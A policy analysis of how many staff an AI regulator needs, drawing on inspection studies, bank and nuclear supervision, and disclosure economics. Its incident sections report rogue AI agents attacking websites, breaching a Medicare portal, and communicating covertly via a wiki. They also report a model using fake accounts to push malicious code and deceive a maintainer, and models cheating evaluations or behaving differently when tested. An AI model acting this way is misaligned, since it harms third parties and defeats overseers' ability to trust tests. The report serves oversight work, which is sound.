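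Gujarat may still have needed more inspectors. The extra visits went to plants chosen by lottery, not by the board. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the results and estimated that the inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as random ones would have. The inspectors' discretion was valuable because they knew something about where to look. Their knowledge was still poor, since they saw each plant for less than two hours a year, over a few half-hour visits.

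The Gujarat problem could easily recur with AI. If the AI Office keeps its heavy fines and recall orders for extreme cases, extra inspectors will do little about ordinary carelessness, and smaller, more certain penalties would do more. A developer may also have a safeguard but not always use it. For example, it might run a filter on its public product but not on the copies its engineers use. An inspector who only checks that the filter exists would miss this, as would one who tests it on a single afternoon.

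*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. All were single-site firms in high-injury industries, with data from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs*. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales. They measured injuries by workers' compensation claims, which are more reliable here than employers' own logs because an inspection may lead a firm to log more of its injuries.

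The agency chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they had to find similar firms for comparison themselves. For this reason the Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates its causal evidence as moderate. A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), supports the finding. It used a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random, and found that each of these inspections prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent.

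Inspections probably achieved more in California than in Gujarat because Californian inspectors can penalise ordinary hazards as well as extreme ones, and fixing a hazard often pays for itself. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. A Gujarati plant gained nothing comparable by running its equipment. AI safety work includes both kinds of task. Securing a model against theft protects the developer's own property, so an inspector who finds a weakness may only have to point it out. Delaying a release for more tests mostly protects other people, so inspections without a credible penalty are likely to achieve as little as they did in Gujarat.

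### Deepwater Horizon and Silicon Valley Bank

On 20 April 2010 an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, was short of staff. In September, an Interior Department safety board reported that the agency had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf, while its Pacific office had 5 inspectors for 23 facilities.

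But inspectors had visited this rig in February, in March and on 1 April, and reported no violations. *Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the presidential commission on the disaster, described a different weakness. Some inspectors relied on company representatives to explain the technology they were inspecting. No regulation required the pressure test meant to show whether cement had sealed the well, and the crew misread that test on the day of the blowout. The agency also took less than 90 minutes to approve a request from BP, the well's majority owner, to place a cement plug unusually deep.

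Doubling the number of inspectors would have meant more visits to check the same list. A few engineers who understood deep-water wells, with time to question BP's plan and a rule that let them refuse it, would have had a better chance of preventing the disaster. Even they might have failed, because the fatal misreading took place within hours and far from any official. Drilling had moved into deeper water faster than the agency had updated its rules and skills. An AI regulator can likewise inspect often and still be checking for last year's dangers.

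Silicon Valley Bank failed for a different reason. It took deposits mainly from technology companies, and its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank closed the next morning. Silicon Valley Bank was one of the largest banks in the San Francisco district, so it belonged to the group that Hirtle and colleagues found to be safer on average.

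The Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct that April. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had identified problems with its management, access to cash and exposure to interest rates. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement to make the bank correct some of these problems, and had not finished when the bank collapsed. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

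Staffing played some part. The review noted that the Fed's supervisory headcount fell by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022 while the banking sector's assets grew by 37 per cent. It also noted that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was. But the supervisors knew enough to act earlier. More examiners working under the same expectations might only have produced a longer list of findings.

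The Fed was reviewing its own supervision, so it had an interest in who was blamed. Its review blamed the bank's directors, the Fed's supervisors and an earlier policy change that had favoured a lighter approach. The delay itself is not in dispute, and it would be worse in AI, where a developer can release more than one new model in seven months. A deadline could help more than another inspector. For example, a rule could require a developer to fix a serious finding within 60 days or stop using the model concerned.

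### Choosing targets without a record of failures

A regulator gets more from extra staff if it knows where to send them. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the American workplace safety agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. Both methods depend on years of injury data from thousands of workplaces, whereas AI regulators oversee a handful of developers and have no data on the worst outcomes.

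Even a long record can mislead inspectors. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* points out that inspectors who follow injury rates miss firms that report inaccurately and firms whose hazards have not yet caused grave harm. Every frontier developer may be in the second group. The article proposes looking for other warning signs, such as financial trouble. For an AI developer, these might include a shortened test schedule, the departure of senior safety staff or a series of small incidents. A regulator can learn something about the risk of a serious escape from cases where agents escape a test and do little damage, much as Hirtle and colleagues learned about the risk of bank failure from bad loans. But nobody has yet shown how well any of these signs predicts a disaster.

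There are so few developers that the AI Office can watch all of them, but it must still choose which models, safeguards and decisions to inspect within each company. It would make sense to let experienced staff pick most of these and to choose the rest at random. In Gujarat, the random visits cut pollution very little, but they found hardly any extreme polluters that weren't already on the board's watch list, which showed that the list was good. An AI regulator needs that check more, because its first watch list will be largely guesswork.

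But random selection will not quickly show whether the inspections work. Suppose five developers each make 30 important safety decisions a year, one in five decisions has a serious defect, and the regulator examines half of them at random. If examination reduced defects by 9 per cent, as the workplace inspections reduced injuries, the share of examined decisions with a defect would fall from 20 per cent to 18.2. By a standard calculation, the regulator would need about 7,500 decisions in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. With 75 decisions a year in each group, that would take a century. One year's data could reveal only a very large effect, such as a fall from 20 per cent to 5. Even that might not show, because the same managers make the examined and unexamined decisions and may take more care over both.

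The AI Office will have to judge its staff's work case by case. It could record what each developer planned before an inspection, what the inspectors asked for and what the developer then changed. Such a record cannot prove that the inspectors caused the change. But if a dated plan showed that a developer intended to release a model without a certain test, and the developer ran the test after inspectors asked for it, that would be better evidence of their effect than the number of inspections.

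## What developers know and regulators do not

A dated release plan is useful evidence only if the regulator can get it, and the developer decides what to write down and often what to hand over. Premise 2 of the case for staffing is that officials can overcome this information asymmetry. The term covers four problems, and hiring helps much more with one of them than with the others.

1. The developer knows a fact and does not tell the regulator. A bad test result may be sitting in a file. Economists call this hidden information. Officials can ask for the file, but they need a law that obliges the developer to answer truthfully.
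2. Nobody outside the company can observe what it does. Its engineers may skim the safety logs before a release instead of reading them, and no document will record the difference. Economists call this hidden action. More staff help only if they can work inside the company or see its records as the work goes on.
3. The regulator has the evidence but cannot interpret it. Skilled staff are the main remedy, along with computing power.
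4. The developer does not know the fact either. Officials cannot extract what nobody has found, though they can require the developer to keep records and search them.

### Who knew what in the summer of 2026

OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced this the same week, according to SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*. For a week after the attack ended, an official who asked OpenAI whether its agents had attacked anyone could have received an honest but wrong answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated and counted about 700 agents that had taken part.

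OpenAI then searched its older records and found more incidents. In one, on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government released.

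| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | Nobody, as far as the documents show |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from 11 September, staff at the agency that runs Medicare |

OpenAI sent its warning to a Services Australia email address for tip-offs from the public. The agency checks that inbox once a day and opened the message about 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute were told nine days after the email. Better staffing in Canberra could have shortened that nine-day delay, but not the 83 days before OpenAI sent the email.

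Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review past training incidents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

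No AI regulator could do that review itself. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of data. At that rate, CAISI's annual budget would last 20 days. OpenAI also uses its own models to help with the search, so someone independent should check a sample of the results. A regulator can realistically order such a search, check the sample and set a deadline for notifying victims. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations.

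In another case, earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. The company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, though unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. OpenAI then conceded that such incidents called for more openness (Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026)).

Outsiders could find this incident because the agents had left traces on a public website, and they would have had nothing to examine if the agents had stayed on OpenAI's own network. A letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites researchers who found that agents had used the website to communicate with each other for weeks. Researchers soon linked the company's agents to at least 12 more sites (Nolan, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

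### Why silence should give a firm away

An argument from economics implies that a regulator should not have to search for bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) study sellers who know more than their buyers. The seller can stay silent but cannot lie undetected. A sceptical buyer therefore treats silence as bad news, and the seller ends up disclosing everything.

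Suppose five developers have models with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 serious defects. Each developer knows its own number and can prove it at no cost. The regulator knows this, and delays each release by one week for every defect it expects in the model.

If all five developers stay silent, the regulator expects each to have the average of 4 defects and delays each for four weeks. The developers with 0 and 2 defects do better by disclosing. The average among those still silent is then 6, so the developer with 4 defects discloses too. That leaves the developers with 6 and 8, whose average is 7, so the one with 6 discloses. Only the developer with 8 defects is still silent, and the regulator can now work out its number.

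This would make a small regulator's work much easier, since it would only have to check the proofs that developers brought to it. But the argument fails if the regulator cannot check them, because all five developers would then claim to have no defects. The regulator would learn nothing and go back to delaying everyone for four weeks, which penalises the safest developer and favours the most dangerous one.

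Spot checks can deter lying if the penalty is large enough. Without checks, the developer with 8 defects saves eight weeks by lying. If the regulator checks one claim in five and recognises every lie it checks, it must delay a liar by at least 40 weeks to make lying unprofitable. This is the deterrence condition again, and more staff who can recognise a false claim would allow a smaller penalty.

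The argument also fails if the regulator does not know that the evidence exists. Suppose five more developers have models with the same range of defects but never ran the tests. They have nothing to disclose, and the regulator cannot tell them apart from developers who are hiding a result. The tested developers with 0, 2 and 4 defects still disclose, but those with 6 and 8 now prefer to stay silent, because the average among the seven silent developers is just under 5. The developer with 8 defects avoids about three weeks of delay. Requiring every developer to run the tests and report that it has done so would help more here than adding inspectors.

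Before 10 September, nobody in the Australian government knew that OpenAI had something to report about Medicare, so officials could not infer anything from its silence.

A developer may also have a reason for silence unrelated to defects. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' finding that this was the first major model to bypass the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials suspected American protectionism because Anthropic had apparently refused only their testers. They could have suspected a bad result if it had refused every tester, but as it was, they could infer very little about the model from the refusal.

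One refusal does not establish a policy, and AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at about the same time. But on 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might not get either company's next models. AISI has the staff to test them but no right to access them. A parliamentary committee has proposed giving the institute a statutory basis, according to a law firm's overview on Mondaq. That would secure access only if the statute required developers to submit their models.

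### What a tester can establish

Testers get different degrees of access to a model. Those who see only its outputs can show that it is capable of a dangerous task by getting it to complete one. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model is incapable, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or weaker safeguards. Some testers get a version with certain safeguards switched off, which makes a failure more informative.

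Internal records, such as test results, logs of what agents did and messages about a release, let a tester check the company as well as the model. The most useful are often reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while it works towards an answer. A trace may contain a statement that the model is probably being tested, or a reason for an odd action. But the trace may leave out the real reasons for the model's actions, and the developer may hand over incomplete records.

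A tester with full access to a model, including its weights, can retrain it to see whether a hidden ability emerges, examine its inner workings, and confirm that it is the same model the company uses. But this access does not show what the company does with the model. A tester who had OpenAI's weights but not its logs would not have found the Medicare breach.

AISI had complete records of its own test runs in July but still could not answer some important questions from them. It gave seven models a computer-security exercise in 122 runs, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with a public software project and deceive the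 person in charge of it, who refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. An institute with more than 100 technical staff had missed what agents were doing in its own tests for up to three days. AISI says nobody had set up monitoring of the exercise while it ran. It is now adding this, which should help more than having extra people read transcripts afterwards.

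AISI could establish what the agents did, but it cannot say with certainty when the main agent understood that it was acting on the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. By October AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 had been the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But these two organisations, among the best equipped in the field, disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had noticed that they were being tested. The two explanations have opposite implications for safety.

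### Cheap tests understate what a model can do

Good testers also need computing power. A test of an AI agent usually stops once the agent has used a fixed number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI found that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the most advanced models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on computer-security tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours, and that raising the limit to 50 million extended this to tasks of roughly 14 hours. Models finished a harder exercise, which would take an expert about 20 hours, only when they had at least 30 million tokens.

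A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which matter most for judging danger. The error is also growing, because newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones. The error does not affect every subject. On a set of healthcare questions, for instance, every model stopped improving long before reaching the usual limit.

AISI estimates that a model needs billions of tokens to do work that would take a person a week. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, one run of a billion tokens would cost $10,000, and ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $10 million, CAISI's entire appropriation. An office could buy fewer runs. It could also accept free use of the model from the developer, but the developer would then control how thorough the test was. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, which would help small offices most.

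Giving models larger budgets in evaluations does not remove the need for staff. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score can be misleading. Staff have to examine how the model got its result, and longer runs give them more to examine. After the July incident, AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading, and a regulator will probably have to do the same.

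### Models that never leave the company

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, is the hardest activity for a regulator to see. A public release attracts users, researchers, journalists and competitors, who find problems at no cost to the regulator. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use brings none of this outside scrutiny. Internal models also tend to have fewer restraints. Companies often use versions that comply with any request, and may let them run code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. The agent in the Medicare breach was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

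Developers have strong reasons to use their best models internally. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. A fault in an internal model could therefore affect later models before any outsider has seen any of them.

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator must already know that a model exists before it can use any power it has to demand detailed information about it. The AI Office's right to request documents has this weakness. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must submit a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the office mainly receives a general description of the developer's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

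Developers also change internal models without a release date to prompt a new check. A developer might assess a model in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March the assessment may no longer describe the model accurately, even though no single change was large enough to report.

California and New York go further than the EU on internal use by requiring large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from it. The table lists the two states' other main requirements, as Kwon and Casper found them in January 2026.

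| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Every quarter | Every quarter |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report where death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle critical safety risks | None |

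These duties fix part of the problem with the argument about silence. New York's officials know from registration whom to ask. Each quarterly summary is a dated account from the developer, and if it leaves out something that later becomes public, officials can ask why. Five developers would file only 20 summaries a year, which a very small office could read.

Checking developers' disclosures would be far more work, and neither law provides a way to do it. Developers submit summaries without the underlying test data. Each developer also decides when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Both laws require an assessment before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

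If a 15-day reporting deadline had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, it would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to an office in California, and a breach that exposed no patient records and injured nobody may not count as a critical safety incident. No deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

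### When the overseer cannot understand the system

All these remedies assume that officials can use the information they receive. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that this assumption will stop holding as AI systems improve. The paper compares six oversight arrangements, ranging from those for software that predicts reoffending to AI developers' voluntary commitments. If the only obstacle is that a company keeps a simple formula secret, making it publish the formula restores oversight. But if a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it, an evaluator may not know how the model will behave in use, even with access to its weights and training logs. Disclosure also does little when the developer sets the standard, runs the test and interprets the result, because no outsider is in a position to judge.

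Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model will misbehave in real use. Such a model recognises a test 80 per cent of the time and behaves well, and otherwise misbehaves. A sound model always behaves well. One clean test lowers the regulator's estimate only from 10 per cent to about 8, while ten independent clean tests lower it to about 1 per cent. But if the model recognises all ten by the same clue, they provide no more evidence than one. Staff who can design different kinds of tests are therefore more useful than staff who can repeat the same one.

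Rost's evidence for the general claim is thin. One person gave all the ratings, and the arrangements for the most capable models are also the newest and legally the weakest. Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot show whether capable models or weak institutions cause the trouble, and offers the patterns as hypotheses.

The main reply is that overseers can judge a developer's procedures and demand proof without fully understanding its models. An official can ask whether the developer chose its pass mark before it saw the results, whether managers overruled the safety team, and whether anyone watched the agents during a test. If the answers are poor and the law allows it, the official can refuse permission or order the developer to stop. Rost accepts part of this, agreeing that a regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how a system works inside.

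A developer has to rely largely on tests to prove that a model is safe. If no test can show this, a demand for proof amounts to a ban, and a government that does not want a ban will settle for something weaker. A developer may also follow a sound procedure and still end up with a model that deceives its testers.

In the disagreement between AISI and Anthropic, for example, an overseer that demands proof can treat the newer models' improvement as unproven until Anthropic shows similar behaviour in records of ordinary use, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested. The overseer does not have to decide whether AISI or Anthropic is right, but it does need access to the records and a few people who know what to look for.

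For now the reply is stronger, because the clearest failures of 2026 were ordinary. OpenAI told Australia late, and AISI ran risky tests without live monitoring. A competent auditor could have criticised both without understanding the models. Rost's objection is strongest when a model has passed every test and officials must decide whether to believe the results. More skilled staff can reduce that uncertainty, but nobody yet knows how to remove it.

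### Whistleblowers

An employee who knows that a test result exists can tell officials exactly what to ask for. Such tips are a cheap way for a regulator to deal with withheld facts. In the example from the deterrence section, the developer withheld the crucial result in 60 per cent of cases, and one inspection found only 20 per cent of breaches. Suppose an insider reports one in four of those withheld results, and officials can prove the breach every time. One inspection plus the tips then finds 35 per cent of breaches, which is just enough to deter the developer. Finding that many without tips would take three inspections.

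The wiki incident suggests that such people exist, though the story came out through reporters rather than a regulator. A regulator could have done more with the same information, because a journalist can embarrass a company but cannot demand its logs.

California's law requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, and to send monthly updates on the investigation. The protection covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices an agent behaving strangely may fall outside it. Kwon and Casper observe that the insider must also recognise the problem, understand why it matters to a regulator and accept a risk to their career. Whistleblowers also cannot report what nobody in the company has noticed, and nobody had noticed the Medicare breach before August.

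The AI Office also has its own whistleblower channel. It needs only a few staff, but they must distinguish a serious technical warning from a workplace grievance, protect the source and act before the developer's next release. They must also read messages promptly. OpenAI's warning to Australia went unread for a day and a half, and an anonymous tip with no company name on it could easily wait longer.

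## How many people a dedicated supervision team needs

An anonymous tip is most useful to officials who already know the company, because they can tell which team it describes and which log would confirm it. Banking and nuclear regulators employ such officials because they practise supervision, in which staff have broad rights to information and the discretion to decide how to respond without further approval. Wills proposes the same approach for AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*.

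Under his proposal, the law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports on each developer's work, safety measures and test results. They could ask for further documents, interview employees at any level and sit in on internal meetings. At first they would mostly spread good safety practices between developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

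In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only where three conditions hold: no other kind of regulation can do the job, the job is important enough to justify the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision can succeed. The last condition depends heavily on staff.

### Watching one company all the time

Supervision of the largest banks and of nuclear plants is also continuous, so officials receive information all year instead of at set inspections, and dedicated, so each large firm has its own team. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working solely on each of the eight largest American bank groups, or 120 to 160 people in all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally kept at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, which comes to at least 108 people for 54 plants. Specialists from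 its regional offices visit to help them.

Resident inspectors need offices at the plant because much of what they check is physical. Bank supervisors can do nearly all their work remotely, and British ones mostly do. An AI team could probably work remotely too, except when an examination required full access to a model.

AI resembles banking and nuclear power in several ways that favour this approach. Companies can learn to satisfy a fixed reporting form while ignoring its purpose, but this is harder when officials may ask unexpected questions. The companies are also so complicated that an outsider needs months to learn how one works. Problems can also build up between scheduled inspections, especially when a developer uses new models internally long before release.

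Dedicated teams are expensive, so they make sense only where accidents would do great damage and there are few firms to supervise. Three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI, fewer than the eight bank groups. Politics may also partly explain the nuclear arrangement, since reactor accidents frighten the public more than other accidents that do similar damage.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. Bank supervisors can ask for value at risk, an estimate of how much a bank could lose over a bad period. Nuclear inspectors have core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance of serious damage to a reactor's fuel. AI has no accepted equivalent. This strengthens the case for discretion, because nobody knows enough to write good fixed rules. But an AI team may also need more people than a bank team, because its members have to work out what to measure before they can check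 it.

### What the team does

Bank supervisors spend most of their time reading. A large bank sends them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on its business and its risks. They also meet its staff regularly, from directors to specialists, and plan each year which subjects to examine in depth.

To see how these tasks fit together in AI, suppose a developer reports that its new model refused 98 per cent of 200 dangerous requests about biology, up from 80 per cent for the previous model, but does not explain the improvement. At the next weekly meeting, the supervisors ask about it. Eisenbach and colleagues (2015) give an example of a helpful question in their description of the Federal Reserve's work at large banks: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" The developer's safety staff reply that they trained the new model on similar requests. The model may have learned to refuse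 dangerous help, or only to recognise the wording of the test.

The team borrows two biologists from elsewhere in the regulator. They write 200 new, equally difficult requests, worded differently, and put them to the model. It refuses 170, or 85 per cent. A model that really refused 98 per cent would have let through about four, so chance cannot explain the 30 failures. The team has learned that the safeguard is weaker than reported and that the developer's testing did not detect this.

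The faulty testing is the more useful discovery, because it may have affected other safeguards too. The Federal Reserve mainly checks that a bank has a sound process for finding and managing risks, and leaves the bank responsible for the risks. It examines the underlying data when a question is especially important or it suspects the bank's summary is misleading. An AI supervision team could likewise tell the developer to improve its testing, then check the next results. This takes far fewer people than testing every safeguard.

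If the developer does nothing, the team escalates from advice to a formal demand, and then to delaying the release. The team should set dates for these steps in advance to avoid the kind of delay that preceded Silicon Valley Bank's collapse.

Even a good team depends on the developer to collect and select most of what it reads. Bank supervisors can inspect traders' work emails but can't monitor what they say to each other in person. A developer has some reason to be open, because evasive answers can lead to a longer and more disruptive examination.

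### Estimates of the staff required

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Public vs Private Bodies* that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. They studied nine auditing arrangements, mostly in American industries. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where accidents could badly harm outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, and where checking a firm's claims was expensive or involved sensitive information.

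To estimate the staff needed for AI, they divided the government's auditing staff in each industry by the industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the American advanced AI industry in 2024. The table gives four of their cases.

| Industry | Government auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Staff for a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | About 40 | 67 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
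| Aviation | About 1,800 | 29 | 600 to 900 |
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 6.5 | 100 to 200 |
| Credit ratings | About 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 |

The nuclear figure is high because it divides a few dozen officials by a market of only about half a billion dollars. Revenue is also a poor guide to workload. If AI revenue rose to $100 billion, the medical-device ratio would imply about 650 staff and the aviation ratio about 2,900, even if the same developers released the same number of models. Some of the staff counts are guesses too. For aviation, Stein and colleagues assumed that a division of 5,140 people split its time equally among three duties. They call their estimates rough and did not measure whether the existing regulators have enough staff.

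They also made a second estimate, from the tasks involved in auditing a single model. Four kinds of test account for most of the work:

- experts in biological and other weapons trying to get dangerous help from the model
- attempts to draw out hidden capabilities and tendencies
- studies of how people use the model
- studies of its effects on society

If the risks proved high, each of the four kinds of study would take 10 to 100 people for a month, or 40 to 400 person-months per model in total. In early 2024, the studies of use and of social effects each took five people or fewer.

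Three European proposals fall within the range of the medical-device estimate. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the AI Act. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

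None of these three accounts explains how the proposers reached their numbers, and the numbers cover different groups of staff. But all three agree that the safety unit, which Pisonero Hernández puts at just over 40 people, is much too small. Gardhouse and colleagues support this by comparing the unit with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR employs about 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks from AI agents, which are only part of the safety unit's job.

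### A staffing sum for five developers

A sum built from the work itself makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Suppose a regulator supervises five developers on these terms:

- Each developer has a standing team of 15, the lower of the Federal Reserve's two figures. That makes 75 people.
- Each developer releases four major models a year or puts them to internal use, so there are 20 in all. The regulator checks the developer's tests and repeats only the doubtful ones, which takes 30 person-months of specialist work per model. Each specialist has ten months a year for this after leave and training. The regulator therefore needs 60 specialists, perhaps 20 in cybersecurity, 10 in biology and 30 in model evaluation.
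- Three lawyers per developer make 15.
- Another 15 people run the secure computers on which the regulator tests models and stores confidential records.
- Managers and support staff add 20 per cent, or 33 people.

The total is 198 people. The five teams share the specialists because a biologist assigned to one developer would have little to do between models, and because someone who has tested all five developers' models can more easily spot an odd result.

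At a hypothetical €200,000 per person, including overheads, the staff would cost about €40 million a year, not counting computing. Banks and nuclear operators commonly pay for their own supervision through fees. If AI developers did the same and split the staff cost equally, each would pay about €8 million a year.

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The upper figure for specialist work is the top of Stein and colleagues' range for the four large kinds of test. The other ranges are guesses.

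| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist work per model | 30 person-months | 10 to 400 | 150 to 1,086 |
| Number of developers | 5 | 3 to 10 | 126 to 378 |
| Major models per developer each year | 4 | 2 to 8 | 162 to 270 |
| Standing team per developer | 15 | 8 to 20 | 156 to 228 |
| Managers and support staff | 20 per cent | 10 to 50 per cent | 182 to 248 |
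| Lawyers per developer | 3 | 2 to 6 | 192 to 216 |
| Computing staff | 15 | 10 to 30 | 192 to 216 |

The amount of specialist work per model changes the total most, because estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. A regulator that mainly checks the developers' tests needs 150 to 200 people, while one that runs every test itself might need more than 1,000. The size of the standing teams, the benchmark people usually borrow from banking, matters much less. Doubling the number of developers would change the total more than doubling any other input, but that number is less uncertain because a government can count developers.

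The total of 198 is close to the two European proposals for 200, but it does not confirm them, because the calculation's inputs are mostly invented. One more developer would have raised the total to 234. The calculation is more useful for judging a particular office. If the AI Office divided its 35 to 40 specialists in the most powerful models among five developers, each would get seven or eight people, leaving no staff to share among them.

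### Growth, speed, discretion and security

The number of developers may grow, because a given capability usually becomes cheaper to reproduce. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, fully supervising 30 companies, roughly the number that received the AI Office's first letters, would take about 1,100 people. Wills suggests starting with the companies that develop the most capable systems, as measured by computing power or other technical criteria. The regulator would then have to raise the threshold as computing became cheaper, or its staff would spend more and more time on models no longer at the frontier. But raising the threshold is safe only if the older capabilities are not dangerous.

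New duties can overload an office even if the number of developers stays the same. Wills warns that a supervisor may acquire tasks that distract it from the most serious risks. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the AI Office now also oversees AI systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reports that the office planned to hire 53 people for its additional enforcement work and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under official supervision. Not all of them would be available to supervise frontier models.

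Examining models quickly enough is a harder problem. If a developer releases a major model every three months and an examination takes three months, the findings on one model arrive when the next is released. Rivals may also release models at about the same time. If four developers released models in one month, 60 specialists would need two months to finish the resulting 120 person-months of work. Stein and colleagues recommend keeping spare capacity and a pool of approved outside experts who can start quickly. Continuous supervision also helps, because a team that has followed a model through training already knows it at release. Findings about the developer's testing process also stay useful when the model changes.

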